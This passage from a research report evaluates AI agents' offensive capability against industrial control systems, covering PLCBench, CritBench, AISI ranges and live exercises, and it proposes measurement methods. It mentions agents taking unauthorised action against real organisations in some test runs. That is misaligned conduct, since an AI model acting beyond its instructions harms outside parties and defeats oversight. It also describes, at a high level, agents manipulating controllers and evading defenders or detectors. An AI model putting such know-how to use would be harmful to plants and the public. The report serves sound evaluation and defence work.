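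A full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Of the open-weight models, GLM-5.2 cost about $46 and DeepSeek V4-Pro about $1.19. GLM-5.2 got as far on the company network as Opus 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse and didn't get very far, which makes its low price less alarming.

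Overall, AISI put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, models able to complete Cooling Tower would become freely available around the end of 2026. But AISI cautioned that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump Mythos Preview made.

The difference matters because a developer can monitor how people use a closed model and ban users, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards permanently. OpenAI, for instance, can make GPT-6 Astra refuse more requests from users it has flagged as high-risk. AISI switched off such safeguards for Zero Energy, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get the same results.

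### What the ranges leave out

AISI itself says that The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are easier targets than many real networks. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alerts. An agent that guesses a thousand passwords or tries every machine in turn gets the same score as one that goes quietly to the right machine.

That omission is probably more serious for Cooling Tower than for the company network. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, as Sabin notes, so even a failed attempt may disturb the process and alert the staff. Repeated failures exposed the attackers at the Saudi petrochemical plant. An agent that needs twenty tries at a controller may complete the range but have little chance of succeeding at a working plant.

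*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) added some of this pressure. Its eight ranges imitate company networks and contain 156 machines, some with antivirus software, decoys or a monitoring operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour. The best of six AI systems, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 31.7 percent of the tasks that started from a foothold inside the network. With a map of the network, the specific flaws and some hints, it solved 46.3 percent. The agents sometimes altered their attacks to get past the defences, but they also fell for decoys, left warning signs and had uneven results from run to run.

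These scores can't be compared directly with AISI's because the tasks and budgets differ. But GPT-5.5, which had also completed The Last Ones, remained far from taking over whole networks here. Completing one range is evidence about similar networks, and a few decoys may change the result considerably.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether agents could break in, a step that AISI's ranges treat as already done. They gave the agents 15 real web applications with a total of 110 known flaws, and GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1 percent, or about 18. Although this rate is low, an intruder needs only one flaw that gives a foothold. The agents also found flaws that the researchers hadn't known about, including one in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program.

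All these tests direct the agent to attack, so they measure its ability to attack rather than its inclination. Agents sometimes go beyond their instructions in such tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the open internet in 10 of 122 runs of a single cyber challenge in July 2026.

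## Can AI agents turn access to a controller into a lasting physical effect?

AI agents can turn access to an industrial controller into a lasting effect on a simulated process, although most of the models tested fail more often than they succeed. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models access to real controllers that ran simulated tanks and heaters. The agents held the process in the target condition in 75 of 240 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accounted for 38 of those 75.

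### Why an accepted command may change nothing

If an intruder sends a new value to the PLC beside the town's pump and the PLC confirms that it has stored the value, the water level may still not change. The value might have nothing to do with the pump. If it does affect the pump, the PLC's own program may calculate a new command on its next cycle and overwrite the intruder's. If the tank does begin to overfill, automatic protection can shut the inlet and open a drain.

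The PLC's confirmation shows only that it accepted a command. A tester has to check the PLC again later to find out whether it has changed. The tester also has to measure the water to find out whether the attack had a physical effect, and keep measuring to see whether the effect lasts.

Engineers who use AI for legitimate control work have a similar problem. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks to measure how often an AI-written control program passes a basic check but fails its task or breaks a safety rule in a simulated plant.

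### How PLCBench works

PLCBench is a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which real controllers control a simulated physical process. It pairs each of four commercial controllers, one each from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, with four processes. Five models attempted each of the 16 pairings three times, for a total of 240 runs.

At the start of a run, the agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and a way to check the state of the process. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which of the stored values mattered. It had 100 actions and one hour. The rules banned reprogramming or restarting the controller and flooding it with requests.

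The researchers first left each pairing alone for an hour to confirm that the process wouldn't drift into the target condition by itself. Then they ran a script, hidden from the agents, that used full knowledge of the set-up to reach the target, so that an agent's failure couldn't be blamed on an impossible task. They also reset the controller before every run and checked that the reset had worked, because a PLC can keep values that an earlier agent changed.

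### Six stages and an independent score

PLCBench records how far each run got, in six stages.

| Stage | What happened | Runs | Share of runs at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | The agent found the controller's service | 191 | 80% |
| Read | The controller returned usable data | 142 | 74% |
| Write | The controller accepted a new value | 141 | 99% |
| Manipulate | The agent altered a value that the process uses | 137 | 97% |
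| Disrupt | The process stayed in a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 | 84% |
| Impact | The process stayed in the full target condition for 30 seconds | 75 | 65% |

A test that counted accepted commands would have recorded 141 successes, almost twice as many as the 75 runs that reached the last stage.

PLCBench scores agents with a program that applies fixed rules to records the agent can't reach, so the agent's own account of its progress doesn't affect the score. These records include the network traffic, a hidden list of the values that matter to the process, and the state of the process, recorded ten times a second. If an agent falsified a sensor reading, the controller would act on it, but PLCBench would still score the true state of the process. The SCADA screenshots that Locked Shields teams submit don't protect against falsified readings.

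The manipulate stage shows only that the agent changed a relevant value. The agent may not have understood what the value did, and a later disturbance may have had another cause. But the process had stayed stable for an hour when nobody touched it, so coincidence is unlikely to explain 75 successes.

### One model far ahead of the others

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 15, Kimi K2.7 in 9, Claude Sonnet 5 in 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5. The overall success rate was 31 percent, but only Gemini's own rate was close to that.

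GPT-5.5 was also the only model to succeed at least once in all 16 pairings, but it succeeded on all three attempts in only nine of them. This unreliability would matter less to an attacker who can retry unnoticed, because one success is enough.

### Getting the controller to respond

The first main barrier was communicating with the controller at all. In 98 of the 240 runs, the agent never read any data.

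Almost all of these failures were on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers. Every run on the Siemens controller and 58 of 60 on the Schneider one got as far as reading data. On the Beckhoff controller, all 60 runs found the service but only 12 read data from it. On the Mitsubishi controller, only 12 runs found the service, and all 12 then read data. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini read data from either the Beckhoff or the Mitsubishi controller, while the other three models failed in all 72 of their attempts.

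Each controller communicates in its own way, and the researchers had only one of each, so they can't tell which feature of the two difficult controllers stopped the agents. In a further 60 runs, they removed these differences by replacing the four controllers with a software version that used one common interface. Every agent then altered a relevant value, and agents held the target condition in 30 of the 60 runs.

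The common interface helped more agents reach the process but didn't help them control it. Among runs that altered a relevant value, 50 percent succeeded with the software controller and 55 percent with the real ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an unfamiliar interface slows an attacker but isn't a lasting defence. That seems right, since anyone who works out how to communicate with a controller can share the method.

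### Holding the process in place

The second barrier was controlling the process, which was harder for some processes than others. In 62 runs, the agent changed a value that mattered but couldn't hold the target condition for 30 seconds.

| Simulated process | Condition to hold for 30 seconds | Runs that altered a relevant value | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tank | More than 85% full | 34 | 25 |
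| Heater | Above 130°C | 36 | 20 |
| Heated tank | More than 85% full and above 60°C | 34 | 19 |
| Four linked tanks | One more than 85% full, another between 45% and 60% | 33 | 11 |

The heater has an automatic cut-out at 135°C, so an agent that overshoots the target by a few degrees sets off the cooling. With the linked tanks, the agent has to fill one tank without disturbing another, although water flows between them. In one run, GPT-5.5 altered a relevant value by its eighth action but needed 40 more actions to get the tanks into the right state and keep them there. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 altered a relevant value by its sixteenth action, then used its remaining 84 without even reaching the warning condition.

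GPT-5.5 had little trouble controlling the process. It succeeded in 38 of the 40 runs in which it altered a relevant value, and its other eight failures came earlier, before it had read any data. The other four models succeeded in 37 of the 97 runs in which they altered a relevant value. DeepSeek V4 Pro often disturbed the process but seldom kept it in the intended state, with 20 disturbances and 5 successes. Controlling the process was mainly a problem for the weaker models, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to hold back their successors.

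The targets were also milder than the word "impact" suggests. The single tank's protection acts at 90 percent full, but the target range began at 85 percent, so an agent could succeed without triggering the protection. Zhou and colleagues consider this a gap in the protection. An engineer might reply that 85 percent full is harmless and that the protection acts at the level where the danger begins. Either way, these runs don't show that an agent could defeat a safety system like the one in Saudi Arabia.

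### What more information did

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they can see more of the process. They repeated 90 runs on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, excluding the single tank, and gave the agents extra information, such as the state of the pumps and a summary of recent changes. The agents still had to work out which of the controller's values to change.

Among runs with a relevant change, the success rate rose from 44.2 percent (38 of 86) to 64.0 percent (57 of 89). Results in the early stages hardly changed, which is consistent with the extra readings helping the agents control the process rather than communicate with the controller.

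The whole gain came from the four weaker models, so good information partly made up for a weaker model. Together, those four went from 20 successes in 72 runs to 39. GPT-5.5 had already succeeded in all 18 of its runs under these conditions and did so again.

This matters for real plants because an intruder who takes over a SCADA server may get both the operators' displays and the ability to send commands. Zhou and colleagues recommend that access to detailed readings shouldn't automatically include permission to change anything. They also suggest restricting access to controllers and checking each new value against the state of the process. They didn't test any of these defences.

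### Substations and specialised tools

Specialised tools can help an agent as much as better information can. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks about digital substations, where equipment exchanges measurements and commands over a network. Thirty tasks use configuration files, 30 use recordings of network traffic, and 21 require the agent to interact with a software simulation of a live device.

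Keppler and colleagues report that, over the whole benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 86.4 percent, three other models scored about 75 percent, and the small GPT-5 nano scored 43.3 percent. They also compared agents that had only general-purpose software with agents that had tools for communicating with substation equipment. The table gives each model's percentage score without those tools, then with them.

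| Model | Configuration files | Recorded traffic | Live device |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7 → 94.7 | 85.0 → 93.3 | 60.1 → 98.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5 → 96.9 | 90.0 → 86.7 | 25.5 → 82.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4 → 97.4 | 75.0 → 86.7 | 31.2 → 82.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3 → 96.1 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 48.3 → 76.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7 → 79.1 | 23.3 → 33.3 | 39.9 → 57.2 |

Without the tools, most models did much better on files than on the live device. They could interpret the terminology and a substation's plans, but often went wrong when they had to act. Some tried to change read-only values. With the tools, the average score on the live device rose from 41 to 79 percent.

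Keppler and colleagues report a gain of 19.7 percentage points over all tasks, from 58.1 to 77.8 percent. Averaging the five models' own totals gives higher scores, about 65 and 83 percent, but a similar gain. They also write that agents consistently failed at some parts of the live tasks. That seems inconsistent with GPT-5.1's 98.1 percent, so it presumably applies mostly to the other models or to runs without the tools.

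Once an expert has written such tools, less skilled attackers can reuse them, so a test without the tools may understate what a well-prepared attacker could do with the same model. Testers could report results both with and without the tools, as Keppler and colleagues did.

CritBench checks the state of a device, not of a physical process. After an agent tries to open a breaker, for example, the scoring program checks whether the simulated device lists its breaker as open. The test doesn't simulate the flow of current or customers losing power, so GPT-5.1's score of 98.1 percent shows that it can change the state of devices, but not whether it can cause physical effects.

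How much more an agent needs beyond access to a controller depends on the equipment. A tank's controller keeps correcting the changes an intruder causes. An open breaker generally stays open until a person or an automatic system closes it, and the attackers in Ukraine in 2015 caused a blackout mainly by opening breakers. But if a second line supplies the same customers, opening one breaker may not cut anyone off. An agent that weakens a protective relay causes no visible effect until a fault occurs.

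### What the agents were spared

PLCBench starts its agents at the controller, so GPT-5.5's 38 successes there don't show that it could have reached the controllers from outside. It had got stuck in the office-network part of AISI's Cooling Tower range. Its successes on PLCBench support AISI's warning against treating a failure in the office network as a sign of weakness with industrial equipment.

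The researchers also supplied the harmful goal. They told the agents that the test was authorised and the goal achievable, and instructed them not to give up after a recoverable error. The results are therefore evidence of what the agents could do when encouraged. They don't show whether a model would target a controller unprompted or agree to help an obvious criminal. PLCBench counted a refusal as a failure, so a low score could partly reflect unwillingness.

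No operators watched the process. In 40 runs, the agent kept the process in a warning condition for five seconds but never held the full target, and an alert operator might have stepped in during the warning. An operator would have little time to do so in the simulation, because its single tank can go from half full to the target in about eight seconds. A town's tank would probably take hours, giving operators more time to notice and the agent more time to correct its mistakes.

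Each process also has only one controller, which the researchers deliberately left open to changes, and nothing in the simulation can break. An agent's success still counts if the process recovers after 30 seconds, so the test provides little evidence about effects that last for hours.

Some of the restrictions made the task harder than a real attack, since an intruder wouldn't have to stop after 100 actions or avoid changing the controller's program. Of the 48 runs that found the Beckhoff controller's service but never read its data, 40 used up all their actions, and a few of them might have succeeded with more.

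Researchers at the security company Forescout accidentally destroyed hardware while using Claude to adapt an existing attack from one controller to another model by the same manufacturer, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). The work took eight and a half hours and $536 in AI charges, and needed significant human expertise to get past dead ends and false leads, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. A broken controller is a lasting change to a device, but the effect on a plant would depend on how the equipment behaves without that controller.

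### Newer models and real intruders

OpenAI has replaced the best model in each test. Since GPT-5.5, it has released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and CritBench's GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano are older still. Neither test included Claude Mythos Preview, the model that completed Cooling Tower. Newer models would probably do better at PLCBench, especially since unfamiliar interfaces caused most of GPT-5.5's failed runs and the Astra models' success in Zero Energy suggests that they are good at working out unfamiliar systems. Measuring the improvement would require new runs.

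Real intruders have also begun to use AI against controllers. On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States. The NSA (2026) described the activity as reconnaissance and capability development. The agencies said that attacks on poorly protected controllers could lead to safety incidents or damaged equipment (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). But *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* (Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI) reports that the activity had mainly involved exploring and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks.

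In PLCBench, every model could read data from the Siemens controller, and in 56 of the 60 runs the model also changed a relevant value. An unfamiliar interface would probably not delay intruders using comparable models for long. Whether they could then cause harm would depend more on how well the plant restricts access to its controllers, how the process responds, and who is monitoring it.

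## What would have to be measured to show that an AI system makes the link?

A test would have to record how far the AI agent got along the path from intrusion to harm, and what happened to the physical process at the end. None of the three exercises records this for the whole path. In the table below, "performed" means that somebody has to carry out the step and may fail, and "announced" means that the organisers tell players it has happened.

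| Link | GridEx | Cyber Storm | Locked Shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the office network | Announced | Announced | Partly performed, with planted back doors and users who open files on request |
| Cross into the OT network | Announced | Announced in 2022, absent in 2024 | Performed |
| Gain usable control of a device | Announced | Announced in 2022, absent in 2024 | Performed |
| Cause a lasting physical effect | Announced, though some utilities use simulators | Announced in 2022, absent in 2024 | Performed on simulated processes |
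| Harm the public | Announced, but players really respond | Announced, but players really respond | Announced, but teams really answer the press |
| Who records it | Each utility, plus a survey by NERC | Observers and players, in notes and questionnaires | Red team, automated checks, simulated users and graders |

Of the three exercises, Locked Shields comes closest to measuring the link between intrusion and physical harm, but it mostly records what happens on computers. According to Ottis, for example, red-team members score stolen data and altered systems, such as a defaced website.

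The 2026 exercise was better equipped to record physical effects. SANS Institute (2026), a security training company, built a power-generation system for it with nearly 70 physical industrial devices, including PLCs and operators' screens. Dashboards showed the state of national generation, and teams could see turbines slow and breakers open. The company's announcement came out during the exercise and does not report how often attackers cut the power.

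### Measuring recognition, execution and inclination

Recognition is the easiest to measure. One proposal is to give the AI system 40 short descriptions of intrusions, 20 of which could lead to physical harm, and ask what might happen next. Engineers would decide the answers beforehand. In one description, the intruder can change the set point of the town's water tank. In another, the intruder has reached a server that is named after the pumps but holds only old invoices.

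The test needs harmless cases because a system that always warned of physical harm would catch all 20 dangerous ones without being able to tell them apart from harmless ones. The tester should report how many dangerous cases the system caught and how many harmless ones it wrongly called dangerous. A correct warning should also say how the intrusion would lead to physical harm and what that harm would be, since "this could be dangerous" is easy to guess.

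Execution should be judged by the state of the physical process. *Cyber-Physical War Gaming* (2017) gives sample scoring rules for a game in which a red team attacks a fictional smartphone maker. The attackers earn 10 points for gaining administrator rights on a computer, which they prove with a screen capture. They win outright if they completely halt the production line, but the organisers must witness the halt.

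A test of lasting effects also needs a minimum duration. For the water company, one proposal is to count a run as a success if the tank stays below a chosen level for six hours. A second proposal, to measure harm to the public as well, is to simulate the town's demand and multiply the number of customers without water by the hours they go without.

Inclination, the tendency to head for physical equipment unprompted, is the hardest to measure because agents explore. A proposed test gives the agent an office task, such as listing out-of-date computers, and leaves two routes equally open, one to the pump's controls and one to an archive of personnel records. Neither helps with the task. If the agent enters the pump network in 7 of 20 runs and the archive in 6, it probably explores whatever is open. Counts of 12 and 2 would suggest it favours physical equipment. The tester should also count the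 runs in which the agent changes something in the pump network, because that is more serious than looking.

### Why one score can't replace another

In the Monterrey intrusion, Claude would have scored well on recognition because it picked out the gateway, but zero on execution because it did not get past the password. PLCBench measures execution but not recognition, because the researchers supplied the harmful goal.

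A low score is just as easy to misread. An agent that never enters the pump network may lack the inclination, or it may have tried and failed. The inclination test therefore needs a route so easy that the same agent nearly always gets through when told to. In an execution test, a low score may partly reflect refusals. Listing refusals separately from other failures would show how much the score might rise if someone removed the model's safeguards.

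### Multiplying along the chain

The chance that an attack gets all the way to public harm is the product of the chances of passing each link, given that the attack has passed the ones before:

P(harm) = P(entry) × P(crossing, given entry) × P(control, given crossing) × P(effect, given control) × P(harm, given effect)

If each of the five chances is 80 percent, the whole attack succeeds about 33 percent of the time. Raising each to 90 percent increases that to about 59 percent. A model that gets slightly better at every step can therefore become much better at the whole attack.

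Each probability in the formula applies only to attacks that have reached that link, in whatever condition they reached it. Rates measured within a single set of runs meet this condition automatically. For example, PLCBench's six stage rates multiply to exactly its overall success rate of 31 percent.

Rates from different tests don't combine in this way. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's Cooling Tower range in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of 48 runs on PLCBench. The product of these rates, 24 percent, is not the success rate of any system, because the two rates belong to different models. Cooling Tower also leads to an industrial control system, so multiplying the rates may count some of the same work twice.

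Running the same model on both tests separately would not be enough to show that it can make the link. An agent on PLCBench starts with a full allowance of actions and a description of the process. An agent that reaches the controller through an office network may have used most of its actions and set off alarms. It may also have found engineering drawings, which could help it do better than an agent that starts at the controller.

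Success rates also vary with the target, so a rate measured on one physical process can't safely be assumed to hold for another. Zhou and colleagues report that on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, the four models other than GPT-5.5 succeeded in 15 of 24 runs with the single tank but only 3 of 24 with the four linked tanks.

Testers also need a rule for shortcuts that bypass the office network, like the one at the smaller Polish heat and power plant. A sensible rule would count such a run as having passed both links and record the route, so that the results don't show it as a failure to enter the office network.

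### An example with two starting points

Suppose a tester runs one model 20 times from outside the water company and 20 times from a computer already inside its OT network. The numbers are invented, and the design is a proposal.

| Link passed | 20 runs from outside | 20 runs from inside the OT network |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the office network | 18 | Given |
| Crossed into the OT network | 6 | Given |
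| Gained usable control of the pump's PLC | 5 | 16 |
| Kept the tank low for six hours | 3 | 11 |

The model succeeds in 15 percent of the runs that start outside and 55 percent of those that start inside. If the starting point made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

Crossing between the networks is the model's weakest step. Only 6 of the 18 runs that entered the office network got past it. If all 18 had crossed and then succeeded as often as the runs that started on the other side, the overall success rate would have been about 50 percent. The water company can conclude that the separation between its networks provides most of its protection against this model, and that a careless new connection between them could remove that protection.

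The outside runs alone would have pointed to the crossing as the main obstacle. But they include only six attempts on the industrial equipment, too few to judge the model's skill there, and the inside runs add 20 more. Comparing the two sets also helps check whether the artificial starting point distorts the result. Three of the six outside runs that crossed went on to succeed, which is close to the 11 of 20 inside runs that did, although six runs are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

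If all six runs that crossed had then failed, the tester should have suspected that getting across had left the agent worse off, for example with less time or secrecy. With a true success rate of 55 percent, six failures in a row would happen less than 1 percent of the time. If only 3 of the 20 inside runs had succeeded, the industrial side would also have been a serious obstacle, and a breach of the separation would have mattered less.

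### How much can ten runs show?

If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7 to 65 percent. If the true rate were 7 percent, the model would get three or more successes in about one of every 40 series of ten runs, and if it were 65 percent, it would get three or fewer about as rarely. The interval excludes rates at which such results would be even rarer.

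If a model fails to complete the attack in all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 31 percent. A developer who reports that a model never completed the attack may be describing one that would succeed in one attempt out of four. After 20 straight failures the upper limit is still about 17 percent, and after 100 it is below 4 percent.

These figures assume that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success, which is often untrue of repeated runs on the same equipment. On PLCBench, Kimi K2.7 succeeded in 9 of 48 runs, but all nine successes came from 4 of the 16 pairings of controller and process. Treating the runs as independent would give an interval of about 9 to 33 percent. Zhou and colleagues grouped the three runs on each pairing and got a wider interval, from 4 to 38 percent. More runs on the same pairings would not have narrowed it much, because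 the main uncertainty is how the model would do on other equipment.

The exercises can't provide nearly this many independent attempts. GridEx has taken place eight times since 2011, and ten more editions would take 20 years, during which the scenario, players and technology would change. Locked Shields gives 16 teams the same network in one year, but they all face the same red team and planted flaws, so these aren't 16 independent attempts.

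By contrast, PLCBench's 240 runs took a total of 118 hours of controller time, split among four controllers that could run in parallel. A hundred runs would cost roughly $17,000 at the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range. Testers who report only ten attempts at an industrial attack could usually afford more.

### What should the agent's results be compared with?

Even a precise success rate is hard to interpret without a human baseline. If human experts with the same tools and time almost always succeed, an agent that succeeds in 15 percent of its runs is a poor attacker and the plant is badly defended. If the experts never succeed, the same rate is alarming. The expert team should include both a specialist in network intrusion and an engineer who knows the process, since few people are both. AISI's estimates of expert hours can't replace real attempts by such a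 team.

Comparing novices with and without AI measures how much the AI system adds to what an unskilled attacker could already do, which is a separate question. Nobody can say, for example, whether the Monterrey attacker would have found the gateway without Claude. In a proposed trial, the tester would randomly assign novices to work with or without an AI system. Both groups would get a search engine and ordinary hacking tools, because real attackers have them. If 1 of 20 novices succeeded without AI and 8 of 20 with it, the difference would probably not be due to chance. Also running the AI agent alone would show whether the person contributes anything.

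Human groups will always be small, because a tester can reset a computer between attempts, but a person remembers the plant after the first one. *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* describes a similar difficulty at Locked Shields, where researchers couldn't measure teams before and after the exercise, partly because it wasn't feasible to repeat such a complex set of tasks.

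The last comparison is a run with no attacker, like PLCBench's hour-long stability check. This matters more with human defenders, whose own precautions can cause failures, as they do at Locked Shields. If a nervous defender shuts down the pump, the agent could be wrongly credited with a success. The tester should therefore run some sessions without an attacker and not tell the defenders which ones. If the tank runs low in 4 of 20 such sessions and in 5 of 20 with the agent present, the agent has probably achieved very little.

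Equipment also fails during tests. The Locked Shields organisers can award a team bonus points if a fault in the exercise's own infrastructure made it lose points. For measuring an AI agent, it's better to discard the run and repeat it, as Zhou and colleagues did. The tester has to define what counts as an equipment fault before seeing any results, or it's too easy to discard the runs that turned out badly.

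## How could live-fire play be adapted to test AI?

A tester could replace the Locked Shields red team with an AI agent, connect the defended network to a water plant, and judge the agent by what happens to the water. This design is a proposal, but parts of it already exist. Researchers have run live attacks on an isolated power grid near New York and on small working water plants in Singapore, and others have set AI attackers against AI defenders.

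### What to keep from Locked Shields and what to change

Identical networks are the most useful thing to keep, because they rule out the starting conditions as a reason for differences between runs.

The test should also keep active defenders, because an agent can set off alarms without consequence if no one is defending the network. Simulated users show whether the defenders have protected the network by making it unusable, and the ban on disconnecting systems helps prevent that. Every run should have the same rules and time limit.

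Locked Shields mainly scores computers and services. In the proposed test, a real programmable logic controller (PLC) would run a simulated pump and tank, and the tester would judge the result by what happens to the simulated water, not by what the operators' screens show. The test would drop the timetable and planted back doors that the red team uses in Locked Shields, because finding a way in and choosing when to act are part of what it measures.

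Software would reset everything between runs, including the water level, and check that the reset had worked, as Zhou and colleagues did on PLCBench. Testers could then repeat the attack often enough to get a usable success rate.

A single virtual test system can cover the whole path from cyber intrusion to physical effect. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (Pramadi, Spyridopoulos and Kumar, 2026) describes a system that connects an office network, an industrial network and a simulated process, and that software can rebuild on demand. The system synchronises records from all its parts, so a researcher can match an event on an office computer with a later change in the process. The paper reports that most earlier test systems covered only the industrial side.

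### A power grid on Plum Island

Few grid operators would let anyone attack equipment that serves customers, according to *Does practice make perfect*, a paper from Idaho National Laboratory. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, avoided the problem by building its own grid on Plum Island, off Long Island. Its RADICS programme developed tools to restore power after a cyberattack and tested them there in seven exercises between 2017 and 2020. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes miniature substations that worked like real ones but had safeguards for the equipment and the people running it.

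In the scenario for a November 2018 exercise, parts of the US grid had been down for a month. Two fictional utilities had to carry out a black start, restarting a dead grid from a small generator and bringing back one substation after another. Sobczak (2018) reported in *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* that the 13.2-kilovolt lines were live but cut off from the wider grid. One utility also had orders to keep the power on in a derelict building at all costs. Fan-driven tube figures flapped above the building while it had electricity, so anyone could see whether the power was on.

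More than 100 experts took part, and fellow researchers attacked them throughout the week. One attack wiped data and forced the teams to rebuild many of their network settings. On the last day, another attack cut the power at all seven low-voltage substations, and the teams had to start again (Newman, 2018).

The teams couldn't trust the control system's data about the grid. One utility at first sent workers to operate switches by hand, as the Ukrainian companies had done in 2015. Some of the new tools used separate sensors to check whether electricity was flowing past a breaker. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020) says that one such tool had given an accurate picture in every exercise up to then, but the article's author was chief scientist of the association that developed the tool. Researchers also mistook normal activity for attacks, according to CyberScoop's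 *Mock grid, real threats*.

By the final exercise, in October 2020, the grid had three utilities, and volunteers from power companies and the National Guard ran the tools in place of the researchers who built them. Twelve private organisations had sent teams over two years. DARPA concluded that the tools could catch threats on a grid, but its public account gives no detection rates.

An AI test should copy RADICS's independent check on whether the power was on. RADICS is less useful for estimating how often attacks succeed, because each exercise began after a successful attack. The programme manager, Walter Weiss, also made the test harder whenever the tools did well. This is a good way to find a tool's limits, but no two attempts were made under the same conditions.

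The US Department of Energy still runs an annual exercise on the island, called Liberty Eclipse. Staff from its national laboratories attack while utilities try to keep the power on, according to the department's *Practicing Defense and Resilience at Liberty Eclipse*. During the exercise, the two sides discuss the attacks and how to detect them, according to the department's *Liberty Eclipse*. These discussions help participants learn more, but in an AI test they would have to wait until the last run was over.

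### Singapore's water plants

iTrust, the Singapore research centre that supplied simulated plants to Locked Shields, also lets outsiders attack its real ones. Its yearly competition, now called the Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown, began in 2016 on a small working water treatment plant.

Attackers in the first two competitions earned points for physical results, such as changing the level in a tank. Adepu and Mathur (2018) explain in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* that the points also depended on how much access a team had needed and how many detectors it had evaded. The defenders could raise alarms but not intervene. *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017) reports that in 2016, six teams made 18 successful attacks, and two detectors built by academics raised 20 of a possible 36 alarms. These figures measure how visible the attacks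 were, but not how many would have succeeded if somebody had responded to the alarms.

In 2017, the teams prepared and tested their attacks with help from a laboratory engineer, then had two hours to demonstrate them. An AI agent with the same help would mostly show that it could repeat an attack, which is easier than finding one.

Ten teams attacked over the internet in 2021. *AICrit* (2023) lists 27 successful attacks, some of which made a tank overflow or upset the water's chemistry. Two had no physical effect, one of them because the equipment was already in the state the attackers wanted. A test scored only on changes to the water would have counted both as failures.

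One team also disabled the server that stored the plant's data, which left every detector without data. The paper reports that its own detector caught 23 of 24 attacks (95.83 percent), excluding this attack and the two harmless ones. Including the server attack would lower the rate to 92 percent. It should be counted, because cutting off a detector's data is a way of defeating it. The attack also shows why a tester's records must not depend on a server that the agent can reach.

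Returning the plant to normal by hand after an attack was slow, and staff made mistakes. Hundreds of runs on such a plant would be impractical without automation.

The competition has since grown. iTrust's *CISS 2025* (2025) reports that 61 teams signed up and ten reached the finals, where each had four hours on three physical test systems for water treatment, water distribution and electricity. According to iTrust's *CISS 2025 Finals Briefing* (2025), teams had to tell a judge before each attack what they meant to achieve and how, then wait for permission. This gives the judge a chance to protect the plant and stops teams from claiming credit for accidents. Teams could earn extra points for stealth. For the 2026 competition, 70 teams had signed up by July, and the September finals added a ship's systems to the scenario, according to iTrust's *CISS 2026* (2026).

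A separate Singapore exercise in 2022 came closer to the proposed test because it combined physical equipment joined to an office network with defenders who could respond. More than 50 defenders from 17 organisations formed five teams and protected the same three test systems against two days of live attacks (iTrust (2022)). However, people played both sides, so nobody could repeat the exercise dozens of times.

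A tester could run the agent's many attempts against a simulated pump and tank, then repeat a few of the successful ones on a real plant, with a judge's permission each time. If the real tank behaved differently, the simulation would need correcting.

### What an active defender changes

A test with defenders shows whether the agent can get through before someone notices and responds, not just whether it can eventually find a way through. The agent can also lose the access it already has if it makes a clumsy attempt.

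In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) measured the difference that defenders make. They had Claude Opus 4.6 attack simulated office networks, first with no defender and then against AI defenders. They report that the attacker succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time without defenders and 0 to 55 percent with them. The table shows the four networks they tested both ways. On the first two, the attacker had an hour to collect hidden markers called flags, and the results are for a single defender with control of every machine. On the other two, the researchers counted the machines the attacker took over.

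| Network | No defender | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | Smaller model defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| One company | 11 of 13 machines | 6 | 11 |
| Two organisations | All 15 machines | 0 | 0 |

The upper 55 percent seems to be the company result, 6 of the 11 machines that the attacker had taken without opposition. It leaves out the weaker defences. The smaller model didn't reduce the attacker's total at the company, and it locked itself out of the network after four hours. When a defender protected only one machine, the attacker still collected 4 of 6 flags on the smallest network and 18 to 21 of 30 on the next smallest.

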